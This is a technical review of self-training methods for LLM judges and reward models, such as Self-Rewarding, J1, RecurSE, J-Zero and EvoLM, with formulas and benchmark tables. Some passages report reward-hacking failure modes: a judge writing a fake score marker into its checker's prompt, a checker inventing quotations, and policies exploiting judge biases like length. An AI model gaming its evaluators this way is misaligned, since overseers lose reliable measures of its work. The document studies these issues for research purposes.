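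In the simplest kind of self-training, a model's own labels contain no new information, though they can make it use its knowledge more consistently. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses this kind, in which a model scores each answer by the logarithm of the probability it already assigns to that answer. Training on these scores makes likely answers likelier. If the correct answer is "1932", a model that answers "1932" 60% of the time and "1931" 30% of the time would become more accurate, but a model with those figures reversed would become less accurate. What a judge can learn therefore depends on where its labels come from.

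### Scoring its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters, on human-written answers and examples of judging. They then ran this loop twice:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5, three times, and the loop averages the scores.
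4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair, unless they tie.
5. The model trains on the pairs, and the new version starts again.

Step 5 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss without a separate reward model. The score of an answer y is

score(y) = β × log(P_new(y) ÷ P_old(y))

where P_old and P_new are the probabilities that the model gives the answer before and after the update. Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.1. If an update doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the gap between their scores is only 0.14, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. The model therefore has to change a lot before it satisfies the labels.

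A model's answers can improve even when the labels come only from its own judgments. The highest-scoring of four answers is usually better than a typical one if the scores are better than chance. Training teaches the model to write answers on its first attempt that are as good as those it previously had to select from several.

On AlpacaEval, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4% over the two rounds. Length bias probably explains some of this, since the average answer more than doubled in length and these win rates are not corrected for length. But the later versions also did better when the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them. The model improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning, which suggests it was mainly making better use of what it already knew.

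The effect on judging was much smaller. This table gives the share of answer pairs that the model ranked in the same order as people:

| What the model had trained on | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|
| 3,200 human-written answers | 65.1% |
| The same, plus 1,630 examples of judging | 78.7% |
| The same, plus one round of its own labels | 80.4% |
| The same, plus two rounds of its own labels | 81.7% |

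The model wrote its own examples of judging, but Yuan and colleagues kept only those that ranked the answers as people had. Training on these human-checked examples added 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-training added 3.0. None of the self-training pairs resembled a judging task. The researchers guess that the judge improved because the model got better at following instructions in general.

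### Judging its own judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trains the judge directly by giving the model a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two judgements of the same answer. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each one 11 times. For the answer whose scores vary most, the meta-judge compares the judgements in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. The method uses these comparisons to rank the judgements, and the best and worst form a preference pair for training the judge. This takes a lot of compute because each prompt needs 77 judgements and up to 110 comparisons.

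The method also limits length bias by picking the shortest high-scoring answer as the preferred one and the longest low-scoring answer as the rejected one.

Over four rounds of training, the length-controlled win rate of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same training without the meta-judge reached 35.5%, so the meta-judge accounts for about 4 of the 16.5 points. The evidence that the model became a better judge is weaker. On 170 pairs of answers with a clear GPT-4 verdict, it agreed with GPT-4 56.0% of the time before training and 57.4% afterwards, when guessing would give 50%. In a second test, each judge chose the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 compared the two. Agreement with GPT-4 ended at about 64.5% both with and without the meta-judge. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain didn't last.

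The likely reason is that nothing outside the model corrected the meta-judge. After one round of training, it preferred the judgement with the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. When both judgements gave the same score, it chose the first one 88% of the time, up from 48%. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from excellent ones. The researchers stopped training the judge after the first two rounds and trained only the model's answering in the last two. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, a survey of such methods by Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), lists biases that the judge and meta-judge share among the unsolved problems.

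### Making a worse answer on purpose

Another approach is to create pairs of answers in which the better one is known in advance. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) have a model answer a question, then write a similar but different question and answer that one well. The second answer should be worse for the original question. For example, if the original question is when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, the altered question might be when work on it began, and "1923" would be a fluent and confident but wrong answer to the original.

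The judge then sees the original question with both answers and writes up to 15 judgements. The method keeps one that picks the intended winner, or drops the pair if none does. It fine-tunes the original model on the kept judgements and uses the new judge to produce the next batch. As the judge improves, it gets more of the hard pairs right, so more of them enter the training data.

Here the label comes from how the pair was made, so a judge can be wrong about a pair and learn from it. Asking a model for a bad answer works less well than altering the question, probably because answers that are bad on request are too easy to spot. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs on chat, safety and reasoning, a judge trained for one round on requested bad answers scored 80.7%, compared with 83.8% for one trained using altered questions.

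The label mostly shows whether an answer addresses the question and gives little evidence of whether it is true. For example, if the model that writes the answers wrongly gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened, "1931" will be labeled the better answer, even against another wrong date such as "1923". Training will then reward the judge for preferring "1931", and the judge can learn only about relevance from that pair.

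Five rounds of training raised Llama 3 70B's RewardBench score from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same kind of judge scored 87.0% when trained on about 10,000 human annotations, and a reward model trained on those annotations scored 88.8%. The constructed pairs were therefore about as useful as this set of human labels.

The idea also works for judges of answers about images. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* trains an 11-billion-parameter judge on synthetic pairs of known quality, which raises its accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 38% to 51%.

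### Reinforcement learning on constructed pairs

Self-Taught Evaluators trains a judge to copy judgements that turned out right. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning instead, so the judge also learns from the judgements it gets wrong. The judge writes out its reasoning and a verdict, and receives a reward of 1 if it picks the better answer and 0 otherwise.

The training set has 17,000 pairs made with altered questions and 5,000 made from mathematics problems. In the mathematics pairs, the worse answer failed to reach the reference answer. Those labels contain information about truth, but they require someone to have solved the problems first. During training, the judge learned to set out criteria, write its own answer for comparison and recheck its conclusions.

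Gains from constructed pairs were large on tests with known right answers, and mostly small where the standard was human preference:

| Judge (70 billion parameters) | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluator | RewardBench | 75.4% | 88.3% |
| Self-Taught Evaluator | Human ratings in HelpSteer2 | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Self-Taught Evaluator | Human votes on MT-Bench, without ties | 77.8% | 78.9% |
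| J1 | RewardBench | 85.4% | 93.3% |
| J1 | Answers with a known correct result | 65.7% | 72.9% |
| J1 | Human votes from Chatbot Arena | 65.9% | 66.3% |

The MT-Bench and Arena votes leave little room for improvement, so we can't conclude from them that these judges learn correctness but not human taste. Two people agree on only 81% of the MT-Bench votes, and the best judge in Whitehouse and colleagues' comparison matched only 68.3% of the Arena votes. The judge gained 5.5 points on HelpSteer2, which has more room for improvement. J1's RewardBench result is slightly inflated because the researchers used that benchmark to choose which version of the judge to keep.

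J1 does more to reduce position bias than the earlier methods. One variant gives the reward only if the judge is right in both orders. Another never sees the two answers together. It scores each one separately, and receives the reward if the better answer gets the higher score. On the answers with a known correct result, the 8-billion-parameter versions compare as follows:

| Judge | Right in both orders | Changed its verdict or tied |
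|---|---|---|
| Untrained, comparing pairs | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| J1, trained on both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| J1, rewarded only if right in both orders | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| J1, scoring each answer alone | 53.8% | 9.4% |

The last judge can't favour an answer because of its position, so its 9.4% are all ties. Training it required only pair labels, so nobody had to score answers individually.

### Rewarding a judge for consistency

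In *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model writes four answers to a prompt and compares every pair four times, twice in each order, which gives 24 verdicts. The method uses no constructed pairs or reference answers. An answer's reward depends on how many comparisons it wins. A verdict earns +1 if it agrees with the overall ranking and −1 if it contradicts it.

The label is a kind of majority vote among the model's own verdicts. Voting improves accuracy only where the judge is right more than half the time. If each verdict on a pair has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of three independent verdicts is right 78% of the time, but if the chance is 40%, the majority is right only 35% of the time. A judge that always chose the more confident-sounding answer would give the same verdict every time, so it would earn the full reward even when that verdict was wrong.

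The method raised the length-controlled win rate of Qwen3-8B on AlpacaEval from 52.4% to 59.9%. Without the reward for consistent judging, the win rate reached only 54.5%, so that reward seems to matter a good deal. These results are only indirect evidence that the judge is accurate, because Ou and colleagues report no test of it against human labels. They also found that the judge came to prefer the second answer when they stopped swapping the order, which shows that a shared bias can easily become part of the label.

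### RecurSE

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RECURSE*, train a rubric judge on scores from a copy of itself. Each training step has two passes:

1. The judge reads a prompt, an answer and a list of criteria. It writes out its reasoning and a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and does this eight times.
2. A copy of the judge reads the same material along with each of the eight evaluations. It checks whether the judge applied each criterion correctly and gives the evaluation a score from 0 (all verdicts wrong) to 4 (all correct and clearly explained).

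The judge then learns from how each score compares with the other seven:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If the scores are 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.71. Training makes the evaluations that scored 4 more likely (advantage +1.41), makes those that scored 2 less likely (−1.41) and has no effect on those that scored 3. If all eight get the same score, they provide no training signal. After each step, the copy receives the judge's new weights.

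The label is again the model's own opinion, but here the opinion is about a judge's written reasoning. One prompt in the validation set asks the model to solve a counting problem and start every sentence of the solution with the word "highway". A judge might accept the answer after checking only the first sentence, and a copy of the model that reads the judge's reasoning could notice that it doesn't mention the other sentences. This works only if the model is better at finding such gaps than at avoiding them.

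RecurSE's training answers come from more than a dozen models, including the original versions of two that the researchers trained as judges. These answers don't change as the judge improves, whereas J-Zero trains a judge together with the model it scores.

### Why a yes-or-no copy failed

At first it seems natural for the copy to answer yes or no as well, with the share of yes answers as the reward. But the judge and the copy have the same weights. Any update that makes the judge say yes more often also makes the copy say yes more often, and that raises the reward even if the judge's reasoning is no better. Liu and colleagues write the copy's score as

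S = aU + bB + noise

where U is the quality of the reasoning and B is the general tendency to say yes. Training can raise S through either term, and B is easier to change. With a score from 0 to 4, a habit of saying yes no longer turns directly into reward, so b should be much smaller.

They compared the two versions between steps 10 and 100 of training:

| | Copy answers yes or no | Copy scores from 0 to 4 |
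|---|---|---|
| Judge's share of yes verdicts | 73.0% → 79.1% | 70.7% → 69.5% |
| Reward, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.465 → 0.698 | 0.484 → 0.656 |
| Judge's accuracy | 72.9% → 73.0% | 72.4% → 78.7% |

The yes-or-no version received more reward but learned almost nothing. The accuracies are higher than in the paper's main results on the same validation set, so the difference between the columns is more informative than the accuracies themselves.

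Liu and colleagues also closed a cruder loophole. The judge's text goes into the copy's prompt, where the judge could in principle write a fake final score of 4, so their system gives no credit to any evaluation that contains the copy's score markers.

### Knowing when to stop

The 0-to-4 score only delays the problem. Late in training, the copy gave 3 or 4 to mediocre reasoning, sometimes invented quotations to justify a high score, and sometimes wrote so much that it ran out of space before giving a score. These failures can't be seen in the reward, because the reward comes from the same copy.

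Liu and colleagues therefore measure progress on 100 validation prompts with about 250 criteria, for which people have checked the correct verdicts. These labels never enter the reward. They are used to calculate a stopping index

V = (A + 2(1 − e)) ÷ 3

A is the share of criteria that the judge gets right, and e is the copy's average error divided by 4. The correct score for the copy to give is 4 times the share of criteria that the judge got right. If the judge gets two of four criteria right, the correct score is 2, so a copy that gives 3 is off by 1, or 1/4 after dividing. The same human labels test both the judge and the copy.

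The judge learns from differences between scores, so the copy's error can count twice. If one score is 1 point too high and another is 1 point too low, their difference is off by 2 points. The average error in a difference is at most twice the average error in a single score.

The main run, on Qwen3.5-9B, shows what the index adds:

| | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy (A) | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
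| Copy's average error, out of 4 | 1.64 | 1.03 | 1.32 |
| The same, divided by 4 (e) | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| V | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

At step 130, for example, V is (0.737 + 2 × 0.7425) ÷ 3, or 0.74. Step 200 is better on accuracy alone, but by then the copy has become worse at scoring, and step 130 is better on V.

The choice of step 130 is somewhat uncertain because it rests on only 100 prompts. The 95% interval for V at that step runs from 0.685 to 0.797, which includes the value at step 200. Still, leaving out a third of the prompts at a time led to step 130 or 140. The weight of 2 on the copy's accuracy could be anything from about 1.6 to 11 without changing the choice, but weighting the two parts equally falls outside that range.

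### RecurSE's gains

At the chosen stopping points, validation accuracy had risen by 12.9 points for Qwen3.5-9B (from 60.8% to 73.7%), 5.2 for Gemma-4-E4B (55.9% to 61.1%) and 3.9 for Qwen3.6-27B (73.1% to 77.0%). These are the paper's headline figures, but they come from the same set used to choose the stopping points. The criteria in that set are also deliberately hard and in the same style as the training data.

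Four other tests played no part in training or stopping, which makes them better evidence. The table gives each result before training, at the chosen point and at the end of training:

| Test | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench: agreement with physicians | 82.5 → 85.9 → 82.9 | 82.8 → 86.5 → 85.6 | 85.5 → 86.6 → 86.5 |
| RubricBench: picking the better answer | 76.0 → 79.1 → 77.8 | 74.9 → 76.6 → 76.7 | 78.6 → 80.6 → 81.9 |
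| ProfBench: expert criteria | 73.1 → 74.7 → 71.5 | 73.1 → 74.0 → 73.2 | 74.9 → 76.4 → 75.1 |
| CheckEval: correlation with ratings of summaries | 0.422 → 0.441 → 0.345 | 0.442 → 0.466 → 0.463 | 0.521 → 0.548 → 0.548 |

All 12 results improved at the chosen point, which is good evidence that the judges learned something general. The gains on the three percentage measures were modest, from 0.9 to 3.7 points.

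On HealthBench, Gemma's accuracy rose by 3.7 points, but its macro-F1 fell from 61.0 to 60.5. The two measures treat disagreements between physicians differently, so they don't have to move together, but the fall is still a reason for caution about Gemma's gain.

The results also test the stopping index, V. Stopping Qwen3.5-9B at its peak validation accuracy would have ended training at step 180, when results on only two of the four tests were better than before training. For Gemma, accuracy and V gave the same stopping step, so the evidence that V is a better guide than accuracy comes from a single training run.

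### Whether the copy has to be synchronised

Liu and colleagues argue that the judge and its checker must improve together. They tested this on Qwen3.5-9B by changing where the training signal came from. The table gives each version's best reported checkpoint, except for the two versions trained on stronger models' judgements, which have only one:

| Source of the training signal | Validation accuracy | HealthBench | RubricBench | CheckEval |
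|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.8 | 82.5 | 76.0 | 0.422 |
| Synchronised copy (RecurSE) | 73.7 | 85.9 | 79.1 | 0.441 |
| Copy that never changes | 62.7 | 85.0 | 76.5 | 0.442 |
| Separate 27-billion-parameter model | 73.1 | 79.8 | 79.9 | 0.471 |
| Agreement with its own majority verdict | 65.3 | 82.5 | 73.1 | 0.447 |
| 6,400 judgements by stronger models | 64.2 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 0.329 |
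| About 17,000 judgements by stronger models | 70.2 | 83.5 | 77.1 | 0.394 |

The synchronised copy clearly beats the frozen one on the validation set and on RubricBench, but the comparison with the larger model is much closer. The larger checker produced a better judge on RubricBench and CheckEval but a worse one on HealthBench, where that judge scored below the untrained model. A developer who already has a stronger model could reasonably use it as the checker.

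The majority-verdict version fell to 56.5% on the validation set by the end of training, below its starting point. SERL's reward isn't identical, but this result is a reason to measure a judge's accuracy directly before using consistency as a reward.

Training a judge on stronger models' judgements gave surprisingly poor results. Liu and colleagues argue that a judge learns only from borderline cases, and that a fixed set of examples has fewer of these as the judge improves. That is plausible, but the training methods also differed. The judge copied the stronger models' judgements, whereas RecurSE used reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of label quality from the effect of the training method.

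A final experiment used the judge to train another model. The trained 9-billion-parameter judge and its untrained version each labelled preference pairs, and Qwen3.6-27B trained on one set or the other:

| Test | No further training | Untrained judge's labels | RecurSE judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 80.9 | 79.0 | 81.5 |
| GuideBench (following guidelines) | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.5 |
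| SOP-Maze (business procedures) | 34.3 | 35.0 | 36.7 |

Better judging led to better training data, although the gain on GPQA over no training is only 0.6 points. This is also a mild test of the judge, because the labels were fixed before training began, so the policy could not search for answers that the judge wrongly accepts. The hidden-anchor audit tests whether verdicts remain reliable when a model trains on them.

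### What people still supply

None of these methods needs people to label new training pairs, and in that sense a judge can improve without new human labels. They all depend on earlier human work, however, and most also use other models:

| Method | Human data it used | Help from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | 3,200 answers, and rankings to filter 1,630 examples of judging | Claude 2 helped choose when to stop |
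| Meta-Rewarding | The same kind of ranked examples | Llama 2 wrote the prompts |
| Self-Taught Evaluators | Prompts only | Mixtral wrote the answers and the first judgements |
| J1 | Reference answers in mathematics, and RewardBench labels to choose the final version | A model wrote the answer pairs |
| SERL | Prompts only | None in the reward |
| RecurSE | Checked verdicts on 100 validation prompts | Other models wrote most of the answers to judge |

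All except Self-Rewarding also started with a model that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues say their method is limited by its need for a starting model that is already reasonably aligned with human preferences. The judge's standard for a good answer comes from that earlier tuning, and self-training mostly helps it apply the standard more reliably.

RecurSE goes furthest in removing human labels from the reward, but it still uses them to decide when to stop training. It needs only 100 labelled prompts for a run that trains on about 6,400. Its comparison with earlier work overstates the contrast by listing an external judge for Meta-Rewarding, which uses one model in all three roles.

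The importance of the validation labels varied by model. At the end of training, Gemma and Qwen3.6-27B were still better than their untrained versions on all four outside tests, so training for a fixed number of steps would have worked without labels. Qwen3.5-9B, trained to the end, did worse than its untrained version on ProfBench and CheckEval. Its reward was not a reliable sign of this decline, and its validation accuracy was still higher than at the chosen stopping point. A developer can't know in advance which case applies, and a judge for a new subject would probably need a new set of checked verdicts.

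## Judges trained together with the models they score

RecurSE's judge learned from a fixed collection of answers. When a policy trains on a judge's scores, its answers keep changing, and a judge that ranked the early ones well may not rank the later ones well. Several methods therefore train the judge, or the criteria it applies, in the same loop as the policy.

### How a fixed judge could limit a policy

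A policy learns from differences between scores. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) shows this with a short derivation. Suppose the policy gives K possible answers the probabilities α₁ to α_K, and the judge gives them the scores E₁ to E_K. The expected score is

α₁E₁ + α₂E₂ + … + α_K E_K

Moving a small amount of probability ε from answer j to answer i changes the expected score by ε(Eᵢ − Eⱼ), where Eᵢ and Eⱼ are the judge's scores for the two answers. If Eᵢ is 0.8 and Eⱼ is 0.5, moving 0.1 raises the expected score by 0.03. If the judge gives both answers 0.8, the expected score stays the same, even if people clearly prefer one of them.

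As a policy improves, its answers to a question become closer in quality, so the judge has to make finer distinctions. Most of the methods below divide each score's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, as RecurSE does, so scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.91 change the policy as much as scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. Once the judge can't tell which answers are better, the policy may start learning from noise, or from a style that the judge scores slightly higher.

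A judge may not need to be as capable as the policy it scores, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. Experiments are needed to determine whether a fixed judge limits how much the policy can improve.

### How J-Zero works

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, ran such an experiment. They train three models: a Challenger that writes tasks, a Solver that answers them and a Judge that scores the answers. Each iteration has three stages:

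1. The Challenger trains for 5 steps to write tasks on which the Solver scores badly.
2. The Solver trains for 15 steps to score well on tasks from the new Challenger.
3. The Judge trains for 8 steps on new preference pairs.

The Solver's reward is the Judge's score, converted to a number between 0 and 1. If r̄ is the average score of the Solver's answers to a task, then

Challenger's reward = 1 − r̄ − repetition penalty (or 0, if this is negative)

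A task on which the Solver averages 0.8 therefore earns at most 0.2, and one on which it averages 0.3 earns up to 0.7. The penalty grows with the share of tasks in the batch that have similar wording, as measured by BLEU. A badly formatted task gets −1 or less.

The Challenger can also earn a high reward with a task that nobody could answer. The Solver trains only on the tasks whose answers vary most in score. This should exclude most impossible tasks, since their answers all tend to score badly.

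Like Self-Taught Evaluators, J-Zero trains its Judge on pairs in which the better answer should be clear from how the models produced it:

- In a role pair, the Solver and the Challenger answer the same task, and the Solver's answer counts as better. Only the Solver has trained to answer tasks.
- In a subtask pair, the Challenger splits a task into three to five parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

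One task in the paper is to plan a week's itinerary in Paris for a family with two children. The Challenger splits it into transport, hotels, daily activities, restaurants and formatting. The Judge then trains on equal numbers of role pairs and subtask pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

The role pairs train the Judge to recognise answers worse than the Solver's usual ones. The subtask pairs are meant to show it better answers than the Solver can yet write in one attempt, so that the Judge can still reward improvement.

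### Whether the labels were right

Chu and colleagues showed the pairs to Claude Opus 4.8 in both orders and counted how often it preferred the answer with the "better" label, leaving out ties:

| Pairs | First iteration | Later iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Role pairs | 87.9% | falls to about 66% |
| Subtask pairs | 21.1% | rises to about 70–80% |

The role pairs became less reliable because the tasks got harder, until neither model could answer them well. The subtask pairs were unreliable at first, because the Solver couldn't reliably answer even the parts, and combining several poor answers made a worse one. Opus preferred the combined answer less than half the time in each of the first three iterations.

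Chu and colleagues argue that the Judge always has one reliable kind of pair to learn from. But it trains equally on those pairs and the subtask pairs, so in the first iteration Opus agreed with only about 54.5% of the labels overall, little better than chance. Leaving out the subtask pairs until the fourth iteration might work better.

The labels also give little information about truth, like those in Self-Taught Evaluators. If the Solver has learned a wrong date, a combined answer is more likely to repeat the date than to correct it.

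### What a learning judge added

The main comparison starts from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model not yet tuned to follow instructions. "Checkable" tasks are mathematics, general reasoning and following precise instructions. "Open-ended" tasks include advice and creative writing. R-Zero is an earlier method that has no judge and rewards answers that match the majority answer.

| Method | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
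|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a fixed Judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

Holding the Judge fixed lowered scores by 1.66 points on checkable tasks and 4.44 on open-ended ones. The two versions performed about equally well for three iterations. The fixed-Judge version then stopped improving, while full J-Zero improved for all ten iterations, as one would expect if a fixed judge limits the policy. The fixed-Judge version still achieved 82% of full J-Zero's gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones, so most of the benefit came from the rest of the loop.

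A second experiment makes it less certain that the judge's ability limits the Solver's progress. Chu and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter Judge with a related 3-billion-parameter one. With a fixed Judge, the Solver scored 19.58 on open-ended tasks using the small Judge and 16.37 using the large one. If ability were the limit, the larger Judge should have allowed more progress, unless it was somehow worse at judging these tasks. Training the small Judge together with the Solver still raised the score to 22.33. Another possible reason for the gain is that a changing judge is harder to exploit than a fixed one.

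The Judge's own accuracy on RM-Bench rose slightly, from 92.61% to 93.95%, with the largest gain on chat (3.70 points) and almost none on safety (0.10 points). Accuracy on the hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, rose from 85.08% to 89.85%, while accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 97.40% to 96.66%. The Judge could easily have learned from the combined answers to prefer long, polished text, so this result is reassuring.

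The words "from Zero Data" in J-Zero's full title describe only the loop. The Judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on a large set of preference data, so the loop starts with a good deal of information about human preferences. The experiments don't test whether it would work without that information.

The open-ended gains also depend on model judges. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B scored those benchmarks, so the Solver may partly have learned a style that several models rate highly. Chu and colleagues used the benchmark averages to decide when to stop training each method, which probably raises every method's scores a little.

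The gains were much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which its developers had already tuned to follow instructions. J-Zero raised its checkable score from 44.13 to 46.02 and its open-ended score from 16.97 to 17.32. Some of the large gain for Qwen may therefore come from learning to follow instructions at all, which most deployed models can already do.

### G-Zero, which has no judge

In *G-Zero*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) remove the judge to address the same problem. A Proposer writes a question and a short hint, and a Generator answers the question with and without the hint. Direct preference optimisation then trains the Generator to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint.

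The Proposer's reward depends on how much the hint changes the Generator's view of its own unaided answer. For an answer with T tokens (words or parts of words), it is

δ = average over the T tokens of [log P(token without the hint) − log P(token with the hint)]

minus penalties for long hints and repetitive questions. If the Generator gives each token a probability of 0.5 without the hint and 0.4 with it, δ is log(0.5 ÷ 0.4), or 0.22. A large δ should mean that the question was hard and the hint gave useful information.

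A high δ can also mean that the hint was wrong. Suppose the Generator correctly answers "1932" to the bridge question, but the hint says the bridge opened in 1931. The hint makes "1932" less likely, which raises δ just as a helpful correction would, and training may then teach the Generator to prefer "1931". Huang and colleagues discard the half of the pairs with the highest δ, partly because their hints may simply give away an answer. This should also remove some misleading hints, but δ can be just as high for helpful ones. Their proof that the method improves the Generator assumes that the hinted answers are usually better.

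The results were modest. After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval, Llama's length-controlled win rate rose from 24.1% to 27.9%, while Qwen's fell from 8.9% to 8.5%. In Chu and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B-Base, G-Zero gained 1.31 points on open-ended tasks, compared with 11.23 for J-Zero. J-Zero used a judge already trained on preferences, so the comparison mostly shows how useful that judge was.

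### EvoLM trains the criteria

Better criteria can also make a judge more useful without changing its weights. In *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B both writes a rubric for each question and answers the question. A much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, scores the answers against the rubric, and its weights stay fixed. The method trains the answering role for 50 steps, then the rubric-writing role for 50, and repeats.

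A good rubric is one that helps the small judge pick the better of two answers. Given a preference pair,

rubric's reward = 0.7 × (score of the better answer − score of the other) + 0.3 × format

where format is 1 if the rubric follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. If a well-formed rubric leads the judge to score the answers 0.9 and 0.4, its reward is 0.65. If both answers get 0.8, the reward is 0.30, and if the judge reverses the first two scores, it is −0.05. The format term is essential, because without it the share of usable rubrics fell from more than 85% to 23%. An earlier version, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, simply gave 1 for a correct ranking and 0 for a wrong one.

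The pairs come from the policy's own answers, in three ways:

- **Temporal contrast:** the current policy's answer counts as better than one from 20 to 100 steps earlier.
- **Inferred question:** the model guesses which question an answer was responding to, then answers the guessed question. The original answer counts as better.
- **Rubric-conditioned:** an answer that the model wrote with the rubric in view counts as better than one it wrote without.

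The paper's text describes a mixture of all three as the default, but in the ablation table the headline result of 69.3 comes from temporal contrast alone, and the mixture scores 67.8.

Temporal contrast counts later answers as better, so it works only while the policy is improving. If the policy starts to pad its answers, the rubric writer learns to reward padding, and nothing in the loop would correct this.

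### What the trained rubrics look like

Training made the rubrics more specific. For a question about the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained model wrote five equally weighted criteria, such as whether the answer correctly uses a method to find the maximum. The trained model wrote three and gave 80% of the weight to whether the answer reaches the correct area, 144, which a small judge can check much more reliably than a proof.

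Across 100 prompts, the share of criteria that were only labels, such as "Structure and Formatting", fell from 21.9% to 0.3%. The share that included a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. This moves most of the hard work from the judge to the rubric writer, which has to solve the problem first. If it writes a wrong value, the judge will mark correct answers wrong. The same model also writes the answers, so it would probably make the same mistake there and get full marks for it.

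The trained rubrics also helped on subjects outside their training data. On pairs of answers to HealthBench questions, the small judge agreed with rankings based on the physicians' rubrics 58.4% of the time when it used EvoLM's rubrics and 52.5% when it used GPT-4.1's. Guessing would give about 50%, so both are weak substitutes for a physician's rubric.

### EvoLM's results

Li and colleagues trained the same policy with several kinds of reward. The table gives each scorer's accuracy on RewardBench 2, the trained policy's average on 12 benchmarks, and its score on AlpacaEval, the only open-ended one of the 12:

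| Source of the reward | Scorer's accuracy | Policy's average | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 86.4 | 59.7 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4.1's rubrics | 36.6 | 66.7 | 45.5 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B's rubrics | 26.2 | 67.5 | 45.9 |
| Rubric writer trained first, then fixed | 46.0 | 68.3 | 35.1 |
| EvoLM | 46.0 | 69.3 | 42.2 |

The scorer with by far the best accuracy produced the worst policy. It is from the same family as J-Zero's Judge, which helped the Solver even when held fixed. The starting models may explain the difference, since Qwen3-8B was already well tuned and further training could more easily make it worse. Li and colleagues also trained for 500 policy steps, whereas ten iterations of J-Zero give the Solver only 150, so their policy had more time to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Either way, a judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it will train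 a policy.

Most of EvoLM's 2.6-point average advantage over GPT-4.1's rubrics comes from HumanEval+, a programming test. On the other 11 benchmarks, the average advantage is only 0.3 points. On AlpacaEval, both sets of untrained rubrics gave better results than EvoLM. This result matters because EvoLM is meant for tasks without a right answer, although AlpacaEval scores also come from a model judge.

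The evidence for training the rubrics and the policy together is a one-point gain, from 68.3 to 69.3. Changing how often the method switches between the two roles moved the average by up to 1.4 points, so the one-point gain could be due to chance.

The judge's size also made little difference to the policy's scores. A judge with 0.6 billion parameters had an accuracy of 22.1% on RewardBench 2, worse than guessing, but the policy still averaged 67.9. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, whose accuracy was 67.6%, the policy averaged 69.0. Li and colleagues conclude that the content of the rubrics matters more than the judge's ability. Another possible explanation is that this policy's benchmark scores don't depend much on accurate rewards.

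### DynamicRubric writes criteria after reading the answers

EvoLM writes its rubric from the question alone, so the rubric can't cover every difference between two good answers. DynamicRubric gives the rubric writer the policy's current answers before it writes the rubric. The writer produces yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5, and a fixed model checks every answer against them. An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

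To encourage criteria that separate the answers, the method rewards each one according to the share v of answers that meet it:

separation = v × (1 − v)

The formula gives a criterion 0 if every answer meets it and 0.25, the maximum, if half of them do. An irrelevant criterion such as "starts with a vowel" could also split the answers in half and get 0.25. If "gives the correct date" gets 0.25, so does "gives the wrong date", because the formula doesn't account for which side of the split is better.

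A second reward supplies that direction. The method applies the new criteria to seven other answers to the same question, already ranked from best to worst, and rewards criteria that reproduce the ranking. DynamicRubric therefore needs ranked data, unlike EvoLM.

Surprisingly, the ranking reward added little to the separation reward. The rubric writer's average accuracy on six preference tests rose from about 38% before training to 58.1% with both rewards, 56.9% with separation alone and 52.7% with ranking alone. Part of the improvement is probably just fewer ties, because a tie seems to count as an error in these tests.

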